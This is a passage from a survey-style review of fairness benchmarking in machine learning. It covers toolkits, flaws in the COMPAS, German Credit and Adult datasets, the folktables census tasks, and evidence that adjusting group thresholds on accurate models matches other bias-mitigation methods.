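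FairPrep's first stage applies a method to a dataset and measures the fairness of the data before and after, without training a model. The second stage trains a model on each version and records accuracy and fairness at every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99. The paper gives results from the first stage for three datasets. Each cell below shows the disparate impact ratio in the recorded outcomes, followed by the number of people with a positive outcome.

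| Version of the data | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.360 (11,687) | 0.788 (2,795) | 0.897 (700) |
| Reweighing | 1.000 (11,687) | 1.000 (2,795) | 1.000 (700) |
| Learned Fair Representations | 0.601 (4,664) | 0.786 (161) | 1.000 (1,000) |
| Disparate Impact Remover | 0.360 (11,687) | 0.788 (2,795) | 0.897 (700) |
| Optimised Pre-processing | 0.816 (12,330) | 0.906 (2,793) | 0.927 (694) |

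Oldfield and colleagues recommend reweighing and Optimised Pre-processing, which makes small random changes to columns and outcomes. They warn that Learned Fair Representations, which replaces each person's record with a new encoding, can make the data unusable. On German Credit it gave all 1,000 borrowers a good outcome. On COMPAS it left 161 positive outcomes out of 5,278. The demographic parity difference on COMPAS fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but only because almost no positive outcomes remained, and the demographic parity ratio stayed at 0.79.

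The other two verdicts depend on where fairness is measured. Reweighing scores a perfect 1.000 because its weights are designed to remove exactly this gap. Disparate Impact Remover can't improve a measure of the outcomes because, as Bellamy and colleagues had pointed out in 2018, it changes only the feature columns. Oldfield and colleagues say that it has limited impact by itself, but testing that requires a trained model. Their only results for trained models come from logistic regression on Adult, with and without reweighing. Reweighing brought most fairness metrics closer to their ideal values across the thresholds, while balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) stayed about the same.

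### What toolkits supply and what they leave to the user

Most researchers build their test bed from a toolkit, which supplies code for metrics and interventions but usually leaves them to design the experiment.

AI Fairness 360 is the largest collection, with 71 metrics, nine interventions and ready-made datasets in the version that Bellamy and colleagues describe. Every intervention takes in a dataset and returns a modified one, so a user can swap interventions with little new code. The user still has to choose a metric, because Bellamy and colleagues think no single one suits every context. In early designs for the toolkit's web demonstration, users had to pick a dataset, a sensitive attribute and a metric, which even people familiar with AI found overwhelming. The team changed the demonstration to show five metrics at once.

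The Fairlearn toolkit began at Microsoft in 2018 and has been independent since 2021. Many of its interventions wrap around any standard learning algorithm, including Agarwal and colleagues' reductions method and group-specific thresholds. The toolkit can also compare any performance measure across groups. Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023), in *Fairlearn*, write that no one can guarantee fairness or fully remove bias from a system. They want the toolkit to help people weigh the trade-offs in their own setting. They accept that the right decision may sometimes be not to deploy the system, but a ranking of interventions can't help people make that decision.

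Aequitas started as an auditing tool for measuring disparities in an existing model's predictions. Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues (2024) extended it in *Aequitas Flow* to run whole experiments, because they found that AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn had no set procedure for doing so. AI Fairness 360 can split a dataset, for example, but users have to set up the tuning and comparison of methods themselves. Aequitas Flow splits the data, searches for good settings, trains 15 methods on any of 11 built-in datasets, and compares the methods in plots with confidence intervals. Users still decide which metrics to optimise and how many settings to try.

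Two teams can use the same toolkit code for reweighing and report different results because only one tuned the base model. A toolkit's design can also make mistakes more likely. Schelter and colleagues found that AI Fairness 360 prepared the columns before splitting the data, so a user who added a step such as rescaling could accidentally let information from the test set into training.

### No stable winner

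After several years of comparisons on shared pipelines, no method has consistently ranked first. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the largest of these comparisons, tested 17 methods on eight scenarios with 11 measures of predictive performance and four of fairness. Some of the 17 are variants of one method with a different target metric. The interventions significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases and significantly reduced predictive performance in 53%. In 25% of cases, both got worse. The top method achieved the best trade-off between fairness and performance in only 30% of cases, and the results depended on the task, the model, the sensitive attribute and the metrics.

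The strongest evidence for even a partial ranking favours reweighing. Bellamy and colleagues compared the nine interventions in AI Fairness 360 over 25 random splits, and reweighing improved fairness on Adult with little loss of accuracy. Oldfield and colleagues also favour it, and it was the most reliable pre-processing method in a third study, *Where to Intervene?*. All three studies used Adult and COMPAS, and the first two shared AI Fairness 360's code, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent tests would be. The studies also disagree about other methods. Equalized odds post-processing made no significant difference to accuracy or fairness in Bellamy and colleagues' test on Adult, yet it was among the most consistent methods in *Where to Intervene?*.

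Ranking methods is difficult partly because it requires a single scale. Standardisation cannot determine which of two methods on the Pareto frontier is better, because that depends on how much accuracy a smaller fairness gap is worth. So far, shared test beds have been better at ruling methods out than at choosing the best one. They can show that one method dominates another, or that a method fails badly. For instance, Learned Fair Representations removed most of the positive outcomes in COMPAS, and changing the settings of adversarial debiasing had little effect.

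Defenders of shared test beds reply that the lack of a winner is itself a result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers and practitioners already suspected problems with the interventions, but point out that nobody had measured how large the problems were. Without measurements, they write, the field has only a "belief" and no baseline for judging later improvements. Their results also have a practical use. If an intervention makes both fairness and performance worse in a quarter of cases, an organisation should test it on its own data before relying on it, however well it did in the paper that proposed it.

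## The view that the standard datasets cannot support the conclusions drawn from them

When every method runs on the same data, an error in that data affects every result. Several researchers argue that COMPAS, German Credit and Adult have faults serious enough to undermine the benchmark conclusions based on them. The faults differ between datasets, and each weakens some conclusions more than others.

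### COMPAS: too many rearrests

A classifier trained on COMPAS predicts whether police will rearrest a defendant within two years. ProPublica's journalists collected arrest records up to the end of March 2016, so they had two full years of records only for people screened for risk by 1 April 2014. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the screening dates and found that the two-year file also includes 998 people who were screened later, some as late as December 2014, and that police had rearrested all of them.

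ProPublica's COMPAS file has 44% more rearrested defendants than it should because of how the journalists chose whom to include. They kept anyone they could observe for two years, and also anyone whom police rearrested within two years. A defendant screened in October 2014 and rearrested in January 2015 was therefore included, while someone screened on the same date and not rearrested was left out, because the records ended less than two years after the screening.

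Barenstein corrected the file by dropping everyone screened after the cutoff, then recalculated how well the commercial COMPAS score predicted rearrest. Like ProPublica, he counted a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest.

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Rearrested within two years | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Rearrested, black defendants | 51% | 43% |
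| Rearrested, white defendants | 39% | 30% |
| Accuracy of the score | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| False positive rate | 0.323 | 0.323 |
| False negative rate | 0.374 | 0.373 |
| Share of those rated medium or high who were rearrested | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Share of those rated low who were not rearrested | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The false positive rate cannot change, because it depends only on people without a new arrest and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rate hardly changes, because the 998 extra people had much the same scores as the other rearrested defendants. ProPublica's best-known finding is therefore the same in both files, with a false positive rate of 44.8% for black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants.

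Barenstein accepts that the mistake may matter little in practice, since the company that built the score probably did not repeat it. It matters more for benchmarks, because fairness researchers use the file to train new classifiers. If the extra people resemble the other rearrested defendants, they multiply everyone's apparent odds of rearrest by about 1.44. A defendant with a true risk of 41% then appears to have a risk of 50%, so a classifier with the usual threshold of 0.5 flags more people than it should. This changes the selection rates, and therefore the demographic parity difference and the disparate impact ratio.

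Because of the error, everyone in the file who was screened after 1 April 2014 was rearrested, so a classifier that receives the screening date, or a column that tracks it, can get these cases right without learning anything about risk. Fabris and colleagues warn that ProPublica's own filters are not enough to remove such problems, but dropping the 998 affected rows fixes this one.

### COMPAS: arrests and crimes

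In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) raise problems that dropping rows cannot fix. Their main objection is that the data records only whether police arrested a defendant again, while courts want to know whether the defendant will commit another crime. Police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, so the gap between crimes committed and arrests made is likely to vary with race.

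An invented example shows how using arrests to measure reoffending can distort a fairness metric. Suppose 40 of 100 defendants in each of two groups reoffend, and police arrest 30 of the 40 in the heavily patrolled group but only 20 of the 40 in the other. A classifier that flags exactly the people who reoffend is perfect, but on the recorded data its false positive rates are 14% (10 of 70) and 25% (20 of 80), for an equalized odds difference of 0.11. A classifier that flags exactly the people whom police arrest has a difference of zero, even though it catches three-quarters of the reoffenders in the first group and only half in the second. A benchmark would rank the second classifier as fairer, and collecting more data of the same kind or repeating the splits would not reveal the mistake.

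Nobody knows how large this error is in Broward County, because there is no record of crimes that did not lead to an arrest. Some researchers have proposed violent arrests as a less biased measure, but Bao and colleagues cite findings that the chance of arrest for a violent crime still varies with features of the offence, including race. Surveys in which people report their own offences can help, but the COMPAS data includes none.

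The label also fits the court's decision poorly. Under US law, preventing flight and preventing violent crime are among the few reasons that justify holding someone before trial. The usual COMPAS label covers any new arrest within two years, including arrests after the case has closed.

The columns that a classifier uses for prediction have related faults:

- The number of past arrests reflects past policing as well as past behaviour. Bao and colleagues quote a former public defender in New Orleans, Sandra Mayson, who found that three prior arrests meant little for a black man, because police arrested black men "all the time for trivial things", but suggested something serious about a white man.
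- Officers' records of race can be unreliable. One study of criminal-justice data found the recorded race inconsistent for everyone except people whom officers had listed as black. COMPAS also treats Hispanic as a race, whereas the US census treats it as an ethnicity.
- Researchers can observe new arrests only for people who are free to commit crimes. If judges detain one group more often, the people who remain in the data are an uneven sample of that group. Fabris and colleagues add that the file does not clearly show whom the court detained before trial.

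Bao and colleagues also argue that a fair classifier does not guarantee fair decisions. Judges can ignore a risk score, and some studies suggest that they depart from it more often for black defendants. Local officials choose which scores count as high risk, and the predicted chance of rearrest for "high-risk" people ranges from 10% to 42% across risk tools. An intervention that equalises error rates on a dataset may therefore have little effect on court decisions.

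Researchers who lack this background can make basic mistakes, and a fairness metric computed on the wrong outcome can still look normal. One of the group had reviewed several papers that treated a high-risk rating as the desirable result for a defendant because the dataset codes rearrest as the positive class. Other papers treat being granted bail as the good outcome, although many defendants can't afford it and stay in jail.

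Bao and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using COMPAS as a general benchmark. They do not object to all research on criminal-justice data, and encourage computer scientists to work with people who know how courts operate.

### German Credit: a missing sex column

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for the original data, *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), describes one column that combines sex and marital status. In its code table, code 2 means a woman who is divorced, separated or married, and code 3 means a single man. A researcher who trusts the table can use this column to assign a sex to everyone in the data.

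The statistician Ulrike Grömping traced the data back to German-language sources in 2019 and found that the table of codes was wrong. According to a corrected version, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), code 2 covers both single men and women who are not single. Widowed women do not clearly belong to any code. The correction fixes the descriptions of other columns, but it can't recover the sex of applicants with code 2, because nothing in the records separates the men from the women.

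Researchers have kept using the column. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) reports loans to 310 women and 690 men, but the 310 include an unknown number of single men. Le Quy and colleagues split the column into sex and marital status for their survey of datasets. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) and *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still use sex as a sensitive attribute, the second more than six years after the correction. The original page still has the wrong code table, which probably helps explain the continued use. The gap between men and women that Han and colleagues measured on German Credit has the same problem, because the data don't show which borrowers were women.

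Some of the other errors do less harm. The original table reverses the codes for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appear to be German. Fabris and colleagues point out that this doesn't affect numerical results, because an algorithm works the same way whichever value means "foreign". The reversal would still mislead someone who tried to explain a model's decisions.

Even with a perfect code table, German Credit would be a weak basis for conclusions about lending. The loans date from 1973 to 1975, and the data includes only borrowers the bank had approved, not those it refused. Bad loans were also heavily oversampled to reach 300 out of 1,000, so a model's accuracy on this data is not the accuracy a bank would see.

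With only 1,000 rows, measured gaps are also noisy, as Han and colleagues' repeated runs showed. Age is recorded reliably and can still be used as a sensitive attribute, but the small sample remains a problem.

### Adult: an arbitrary income line

Adult comes from a well-run census survey with trained interviewers, and its records are better than those in COMPAS or German Credit. Fabris and colleagues object more to the prediction task than to the records. Few institutions need to guess whether someone earns more than $50,000, and that threshold is arbitrary.

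*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) tested how much Adult's $50,000 income threshold matters. In 1994 the median US income was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile. It was at the 88th percentile for black people and the 89th for women. A model that predicts an income below $50,000 for every woman is therefore right about 89% of the time. Logistic regression on Adult is 85% accurate overall, but 91.4% accurate for black people and 92.7% for women. Models more often do worse on disadvantaged groups, so Adult is an unusual dataset for studying gaps in accuracy.

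The published Adult file records only whether each person's income exceeds $50,000, so Ding and colleagues had to find the original survey records. For each Adult column, they tested possible matching census variables and kept a variable only if every row of Adult still had an exact match in the census data. They matched 13 of the 15 columns exactly and one more very closely. The resulting dataset has 49,531 rows, slightly more than Adult, and includes each person's income in dollars.

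Because they had incomes in dollars, they could vary the income threshold. They created a series of datasets with thresholds from $6,000 to about $70,000 and trained gradient-boosted trees on each. They then applied three interventions aimed at demographic parity: Learned Fair Representations before training, Agarwal and colleagues' reductions method during training, and Hardt and colleagues' adjustment of the outputs after training.

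The interventions lost much more accuracy in reaching demographic parity when the income threshold was near $25,000, about the median income, than when it was near $50,000. A study that used only the standard $50,000 threshold would therefore underestimate the loss of accuracy on a task in which about half the people qualify.

The threshold also affected the relationship between fairness metrics. When the reductions method enforced equal selection rates, the gap in true positive rates grew steadily as the threshold rose. A researcher testing this method could therefore report a mild or a severe conflict between the two metrics, depending on the threshold used. At the highest thresholds, so few people qualified that the confidence intervals became too wide to compare methods on true positive rates.

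This is good evidence that results on Adult depend on the $50,000 income threshold its creators chose, but the size of the effect for each method is less certain. Ding and colleagues chose the settings for Learned Fair Representations at that threshold and reused them everywhere else, so the method may have done worse at other thresholds partly because its settings no longer suited the data. The boosted model was also very small, with only five trees, though it slightly beat the software's default model at $50,000.

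### The folktables census tasks

Ding and colleagues offered a replacement for Adult in a software package called folktables. The package uses data from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. Recipients are legally required to answer. Folktables defines five prediction tasks. The table shows the size of each task on the 2018 national data and compares the accuracy of two models with that of always predicting the more common outcome.

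| Task | What the model predicts | Who is included | Rows | Commoner outcome | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Workers over 16 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 75.6% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address a year earlier | Aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
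| ACSEmployment | In employment | Aged 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 74.3% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute over 20 minutes | Workers over 16 | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 57.4% | 65.0% |

The income task keeps the $50,000 threshold so that it can replace Adult, but the threshold is less extreme in 2018, when about 37% of the people in the task earned more. Researchers can also change it. The mobility task is much less useful, since even boosted trees beat a constant prediction by only two points, and Han and colleagues found almost no gap between groups for an intervention to close.

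Each task has data for every state and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018, or 255 datasets per task. Ding and colleagues used these to check whether a result from one place or year holds in another. They reported results mainly for the income task and demographic parity.

The same intervention had very different effects in different states. Learned Fair Representations cut the parity gap by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Adjusting the outputs for parity reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. Two researchers with data from different states could therefore accurately report opposite conclusions about whether fairness requires a large loss of accuracy.

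When a trained model was moved to another state, its accuracy and parity gap could each rise or fall unpredictably, and a model adjusted to reach parity in one state often failed to keep it elsewhere. Moving to a later year had less effect. With or without an intervention, models trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate on each later year's data, but their parity gaps stayed almost constant. Four years is too short a period to show what would happen over the decades since Adult was collected.

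They also compared one national model with separate models for each state. The gap here is the selection rate of white people minus that of black people.

| Model | National: accuracy | National: gap | By state: accuracy | By state: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no intervention | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| With Learned Fair Representations | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
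| With adjusted outputs | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

Working state by state made every version about one point more accurate. For this task, base model and metric, Learned Fair Representations is both less accurate and less fair than adjusting the outputs, at either level. The census data can therefore support some firm conclusions about interventions, as long as researchers state which population those conclusions apply to.

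### Two defences of the old datasets

Some authors keep using COMPAS because they need to compare their results with earlier ones. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts Bao and colleagues' criticisms, but its method improves on one that an earlier paper had tested on COMPAS. It therefore includes COMPAS results "only as a technical comparison", with a warning that the dataset has no reliable ground truth about who reoffended.

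This use is reasonable but narrow, because the comparison works only if both papers use the same rows and columns, and COMPAS exists in at least five versions. The warning is also less adequate for some metrics than for others. The earlier results come from Kleinberg and colleagues, whose theorem concerns calibration as well as error rates, and the sampling error distorts calibration most. A score calibrated on ProPublica's file would give 0.5 to people whose true rate of rearrest is nearer 0.41. Authors could address this with little extra work by reporting results on both the corrected and original files.

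The pressure to compare results also keeps the dataset in use, and a warning in each paper does not change that. Bao and colleagues add that authors sometimes have less than a week to run an extra experiment before a conference decision, which favours free, familiar datasets.

Another defence is that a flawed dataset can still test whether an algorithm works as designed. On this argument, an intervention meant to shrink the gap between two groups should do so whatever the groups are, and the German Credit column still divides people into two groups, even if they aren't men and women. Ding and colleagues similarly offer their own data for testing algorithms, not for studying inequality in the United States.

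Some tests on the standard datasets are informative even if the labels are flawed. Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, trained classifiers with an in-processing method whose setting runs from 0 (no constraint) to 1 (equal selection rates). On COMPAS, with sex as the sensitive attribute, moving the setting from 0.1 to 0.7 made the group-fairness metrics worse. The metrics improved only at higher settings, where accuracy also dropped sharply. A user of the method would want to know this whether or not arrests are a good measure of crime.

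The standard datasets cannot support most of the conclusions that benchmarks draw. The method behaved differently on Adult, where the group metrics generally improved, so results from a single dataset were not enough to establish how the setting works. How much accuracy an intervention loses depends on the base rates and on how well the columns predict the outcome, as the experiment with income thresholds showed, and rankings of methods depend on those losses. If the labels are biased, a method can shrink the recorded gap while the real gap grows.

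Bao and colleagues recommend well-designed simulations for authors who only want to test how a method works. In simulated data the researcher knows the true outcomes, can add a chosen amount of bias to the recorded ones, and can check whether an intervention helps when measured against each. But the researcher also designs the simulation and may choose one that suits the method. That is harder to do with real data, which is one reason to use both real and simulated data.

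### What has replaced the old datasets, and what is still wrong

Folktables has become the main alternative to Adult, but no dataset has replaced COMPAS or German Credit in the same way. Legast and colleagues looked for one that would suit Europe, using a search engine that covers the more than 200 datasets Fabris and colleagues documented. They wanted open tabular data that covered Europeans, was no more than 25 years old, and included an outcome that was clearly good or bad for the person.

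Filtering by data type and task left 22 candidates. Fourteen came from the United States and only three from Europe. One of the three was too old, and another, the Dutch census, requires permission. That left Student Performance, which describes pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools and is used to predict their grades.

Legast and colleagues ran their in-processing method on the records of 649 pupils. With sex as the sensitive attribute, the unconstrained model already had almost equal selection rates and true positive rates for girls and boys, and the constraint never improved on this. With age as the attribute, the method easily closed a gap in selection rates. But pupils who are 18 or older have often repeated a year after failing, and past failure is a normal input for predicting grades, so it is doubtful whether the gap is unfair.

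Testing one intervention on one small dataset gives little evidence about Student Performance in general, and other attributes might work better. The search for a suitable dataset is more informative. If a catalogue of over 200 datasets contains only one suitable European dataset, and that dataset has almost no gap between the sexes, researchers who want to test interventions outside the United States will have to collect new data or negotiate access to restricted data. Legast and colleagues therefore recommend looking beyond open data. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are entirely American.

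The new census data give researchers much better records of people than the old datasets do, but the prediction tasks are further from the decisions that fairness interventions are meant to improve. Fabris and colleagues' criticism of Adult, that predicting income has little social use, applies equally to the folktables income task. German Credit and COMPAS are poor records of real decisions, but lenders do decide whom to lend to and courts do decide whom to detain. No comparable decision depends on predicting whether someone has a long commute.

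Better records do not remove past inequality from the labels. Ding and colleagues trained boosted trees on their reconstruction of the 1994 data and on the 2018 income data, which has 32 times as many rows. The gap in true positive rates between white and black people was 11.5 percentage points in 1994 and 14.8 in 2018. They explain that more data can remove errors in a task such as recognising faces, where a correct answer can be found, but income is never fully predictable from a person's survey answers, so some errors will remain, and differences in base rates affect who bears them.

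## The view that adjusting thresholds on the most accurate model is enough

The folktables census tasks are large enough to reveal small differences between methods that would be lost in noise on German Credit. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023; published 2024) used them to compare group-specific thresholds with more elaborate ways of equalising error rates. They recommend training the most accurate model possible without regard to fairness, then setting a separate threshold for each group. In their tests, no pre-processing or in-processing method achieved a better combination of accuracy and equalized odds.

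Hardt helped introduce this use of thresholds in 2016, and researchers have since claimed in hundreds of papers to improve on it. He therefore has a stake in the result, but he and his co-author have released their code and the results for every model they trained.

### Two mistakes in earlier comparisons

Cruz and Hardt think two mistakes made adjusting thresholds look worse than it is. Researchers often compared methods built on different base models, so a new method might look better only because its base model was more accurate. They also compared methods at different relaxation levels, meaning different amounts of allowed disparity between groups. They usually set thresholds to remove the disparity completely, whereas many pre-processing and in-processing methods only reduce it, which tends to lower accuracy less.

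The second mistake arose because the popular toolkits had no efficient way to find the best thresholds for a gap of, say, 0.05. This is harder than finding the thresholds that give exact parity, for which Hardt and colleagues described a fast search in 2016.

### How thresholds equalise error rates

As a lender lowers the threshold for one group, it accepts more of the people who would repay and more of those who would not. The group's ROC curve plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold, from (0, 0), where the lender refuses everyone, to (1, 1), where it accepts everyone. Each group has its own curve, and equalized odds requires every group to be at the same point.

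The groups' curves may not cross at a useful point, so Hardt and colleagues allow a random choice between two thresholds. Changing the odds of each threshold moves a group's rates along the straight line between the two thresholds' points on its curve. This lets the lender give a group any rates in the convex hull of its curve, which is the region inside a string pulled tight around it. The lender can achieve equalized odds wherever the hulls of all the groups overlap, and Hardt and colleagues choose the point there with the lowest expected loss.

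For example, the lender in the first section had a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.10 and a true positive rate of 0.60 for group A, and rates of 0.08 and 0.48 for group B. Suppose the lender has only these yes/no decisions, so each curve has a single corner. Group B's point lies on the straight line from (0, 0) to group A's point, four-fifths of the way along. The lender can move group A to group B's point by refusing, at random, one in five of the group A applicants it would have accepted.

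Both groups then have the same error rates, and accuracy falls from 0.795 to 0.777. Nobody in group B gains a loan, and the lender refuses six more people in group A, about five of whom would have repaid. With a full set of scores, the lender could usually find a less wasteful solution, but exact equalized odds still limits every group to the accuracy possible for the group whose outcomes are hardest to predict.

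Hardt and colleagues estimated what exact parity would cost a lender, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. They assumed that a loan was profitable only if the borrower had at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. Using a single threshold for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit. Requiring equal true positive rates kept 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

### Allowing part of the gap

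With a relaxation level r, the groups' rates may differ by up to r, so the lender has to choose a separate point for each group. Cruz and Hardt solve this as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem in which the quantity to minimise and all the limits are linear. Fast solvers exist for such problems. The unknowns are each group's false positive rate and true positive rate, and the program minimises

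expected loss = cost of a false positive × share truly negative × overall false positive rate + cost of a false negative × share truly positive × (1 − overall true positive rate)

The overall rates are averages across the groups, weighted by how many truly negative or truly positive people each group contains. The program has two kinds of limit:

- Each group's point must lie inside the convex hull of its own ROC curve.
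- For every pair of groups, the false positive rates must differ by at most r, and so must the true positive rates.

Setting r to zero gives exact equalized odds. The table shows the best solutions for the lender when both kinds of mistake cost the same.

| Largest gap allowed | Group A: false positive rate, true positive rate | Group B: false positive rate, true positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
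| 0.12 (the original gap) | 0.10, 0.60 | 0.08, 0.48 | 0.795 |
| 0.05 | 0.088, 0.53 | 0.08, 0.48 | 0.785 |
| 0 | 0.08, 0.48 | 0.08, 0.48 | 0.777 |

A method that leaves a gap of 0.05 therefore has an advantage of almost a percentage point over exact thresholds, even if the method is no better. Cruz and Hardt published their solver as the software package error-parity. Once the model has scored everyone, finding the thresholds usually takes a few seconds.

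### Unprocessing

Unprocessing accounts for differences between base models. To unprocess a fairness-constrained model, Cruz and Hardt run the same program on its scores with no limit on the gap. A researcher can then set new thresholds on those scores at any relaxation level.

Unprocessing hardly changes an ordinary model. Suppose a score is calibrated within groups, so it can be read as a probability. Accepting someone with score s risks a false positive with probability 1 − s, and refusing them risks a false negative with probability s. Accepting is the better choice when

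s > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

The best threshold is 0.5 if false positives and false negatives are equally bad, and it is the same for every group. Models trained for accuracy alone tend to be calibrated within groups, so their thresholds are already close to the best one.

On the census income task, Cruz and Hardt applied unprocessing to fairness-constrained models trained with two in-processing methods, which moved them to the region of high accuracy and large gaps where the unconstrained models were. When they applied fairness thresholds to the unconstrained models, those models moved to the low-gap region where the constrained models had been. The two kinds of training had produced largely interchangeable scores.

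Unprocessing can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose a researcher tests a new in-processing method on boosted trees against a baseline that adjusts thresholds on logistic regression.

| Model | Accuracy | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, thresholds for exact parity | 0.755 | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression, thresholds for a gap of 0.05 | 0.768 | 0.05 |
| Boosted trees with the new method | 0.790 | 0.05 |
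| The same boosted trees, unprocessed | 0.806 | 0.14 |
| The unprocessed trees, thresholds for a gap of 0.05 | 0.792 | 0.05 |
| Boosted trees with no intervention | 0.812 | 0.16 |
| Boosted trees with no intervention, thresholds for a gap of 0.05 | 0.797 | 0.05 |

The researcher's paper would report that the new method is 3.5 points more accurate than adjusting thresholds when a small fairness gap remains. Giving both methods the same relaxation level cuts the lead to 2.2 points. Once both start from the new method's scores, adjusting thresholds is 0.2 points more accurate, and starting from the ordinary boosted trees increases that lead to 0.7 points.

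Adjusting thresholds is almost certain to match or beat a new method when both start from the same scores. If the new method accepts everyone above a single cut-off, that cut-off is one of the options the linear program considers, so the program's best solution can't be worse on the data used to fit it. This doesn't show whether one set of scores, chosen only for accuracy, can beat every other model at every relaxation level. The answer depends on the data, and Cruz and Hardt designed their experiment to test this.

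### The experiment

Cruz and Hardt used four base models and five interventions. Two of the interventions, exponentiated gradient and grid search, are versions of Agarwal and colleagues' reductions method. The first section describes exponentiated gradient. Grid search trains models with a range of penalties and keeps the best one. A third intervention, FairGBM, adds fairness constraints to the training of boosted trees.

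| Intervention | Type | Base models | Pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Logistic regression, random forest, neural network, boosted trees | 4 |
| Learned Fair Representations | Pre-processing | All four | 4 |
| Correlation Remover | Pre-processing | All four | 4 |
| Exponentiated gradient | In-processing | All four | 4 |
| Grid search | In-processing | All except the neural network | 3 |
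| FairGBM | In-processing | Boosted trees | 1 |

For each of the 20 pairings, they trained 50 models with randomly chosen hyperparameters (settings such as the number of trees), for a total of 1,000 models per dataset. Trying many settings gave the competing methods a good chance to do well and tested the idea that tuning an ordinary model is enough to make it fair.

The main experiment used the five folktables tasks, with race as the sensitive attribute, and included the four largest racial groups. A second version kept only white and black people. A separate test used 49,075 records from MEPS, the medical survey, to predict whether a person would use medical services at least ten times in a year. The 11 tests required 11,000 models and 20,526 hours of processor time. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS and German Credit because of faults in their data.

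Each test on the census data followed the same steps:

1. Divide the data into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and train the 1,000 models on the training part.
2. Unprocess every model on the validation data, and choose the one with the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness.
3. Find the best thresholds for that model on the validation data at every relaxation level, in steps of 0.01.
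4. Compare the thresholded versions of that model with all 1,000 original models on the test data.

This is a demanding test for thresholds because each competing method could use the best of its 50 models at each level of fairness, while thresholding used a single set of scores throughout.

### What the experiment found

On each of the five census tasks, the most accurate model used boosted trees. Its accuracy ranged from 0.713 for predicting long commutes to 0.831 for predicting employment. With adjusted thresholds, that model matched or beat all the others at every level of equalized odds on every task. "Matched" means within a 95% confidence interval, so some methods may be better than thresholds by an amount too small to detect.

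Among the competing methods, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM had the best trade-offs. Learned Fair Representations could reach small gaps, but only by losing a lot of accuracy. On the income and health insurance tasks, no model built on logistic regression came close to the best combinations of accuracy and fairness, whatever intervention it used. Exponentiated gradient and grid search took ten to a hundred times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees.

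The results were the same with two groups, but the problem was much easier. On the income task, the equalized odds difference of the most accurate model fell from 0.38 with four groups to 0.16 with two. On the mobility and employment tasks, the difference with two groups was below 0.01, which leaves almost no disparity for an intervention to reduce. Cruz and Hardt advise against using those two tasks with only two groups.

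Threshold adjustment also matched or beat every other method tested on MEPS, but the confidence intervals were wide, so this result is much weaker evidence than the census results.

On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model had been trained with a fairness method. The method was Correlation Remover for commuting and employment, and grid search for mobility. Cruz and Hardt chose these models after unprocessing, which discards whatever the method did to the thresholds, so the models' advantage came from more accurate scores. They conclude that where such a method led to a fairer classifier, it did so by predicting better, and that adjusting the thresholds on those scores could then produce any balance of accuracy and fairness.

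Cruz and Hardt suggest that a fairness method might predict better because of its extra computation, and they cite research in which fairness constraints improved learning from mislabelled data. Chance may also have played a part. Only 50 of the 300 models based on boosted trees had no intervention, so the fairness methods had five times as many chances to produce the most accurate one.

On the three tasks, someone who trained only ordinary models would have started with less accurate scores on the validation data than Cruz and Hardt did. Their experiment therefore supports trying many kinds of model, including some designed for fairness, and then adjusting the thresholds of the most accurate one.

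### Why good scores should be enough

Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that adjusting thresholds is the best possible method if the scores are Bayes optimal, meaning that each score is the person's true probability of a positive outcome given everything in their record, including their group. The best classifier that satisfies equalized odds then needs only this score and the person's group.

The proof starts with any classifier that uses the full records. Each person's record is then replaced with that of a random person who has the same group and the same perfect score, and the classifier decides on the replacement. The score already contains everything the record reveals about the outcome, so the swap doesn't change the classifier's accuracy or its error rates in each group. After the swap, decisions depend only on the score, the group and chance.

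Real scores are never perfect, so Hardt and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. Let d be the largest difference between the real score and the perfect one in the share of people above any threshold, checked separately for each combination of group and true outcome. Then

extra loss ≤ 2√2 × d

If d is 0.01, thresholds on the real score lose at most 2.8 percentage points of accuracy compared with the best possible fair classifier. This bound explains why accurate scores lead to good results, but it can't be used to rank methods in a benchmark, because they often differ by less than 2.8 points. Nobody can measure d on real data either, because nobody knows each person's true probability.

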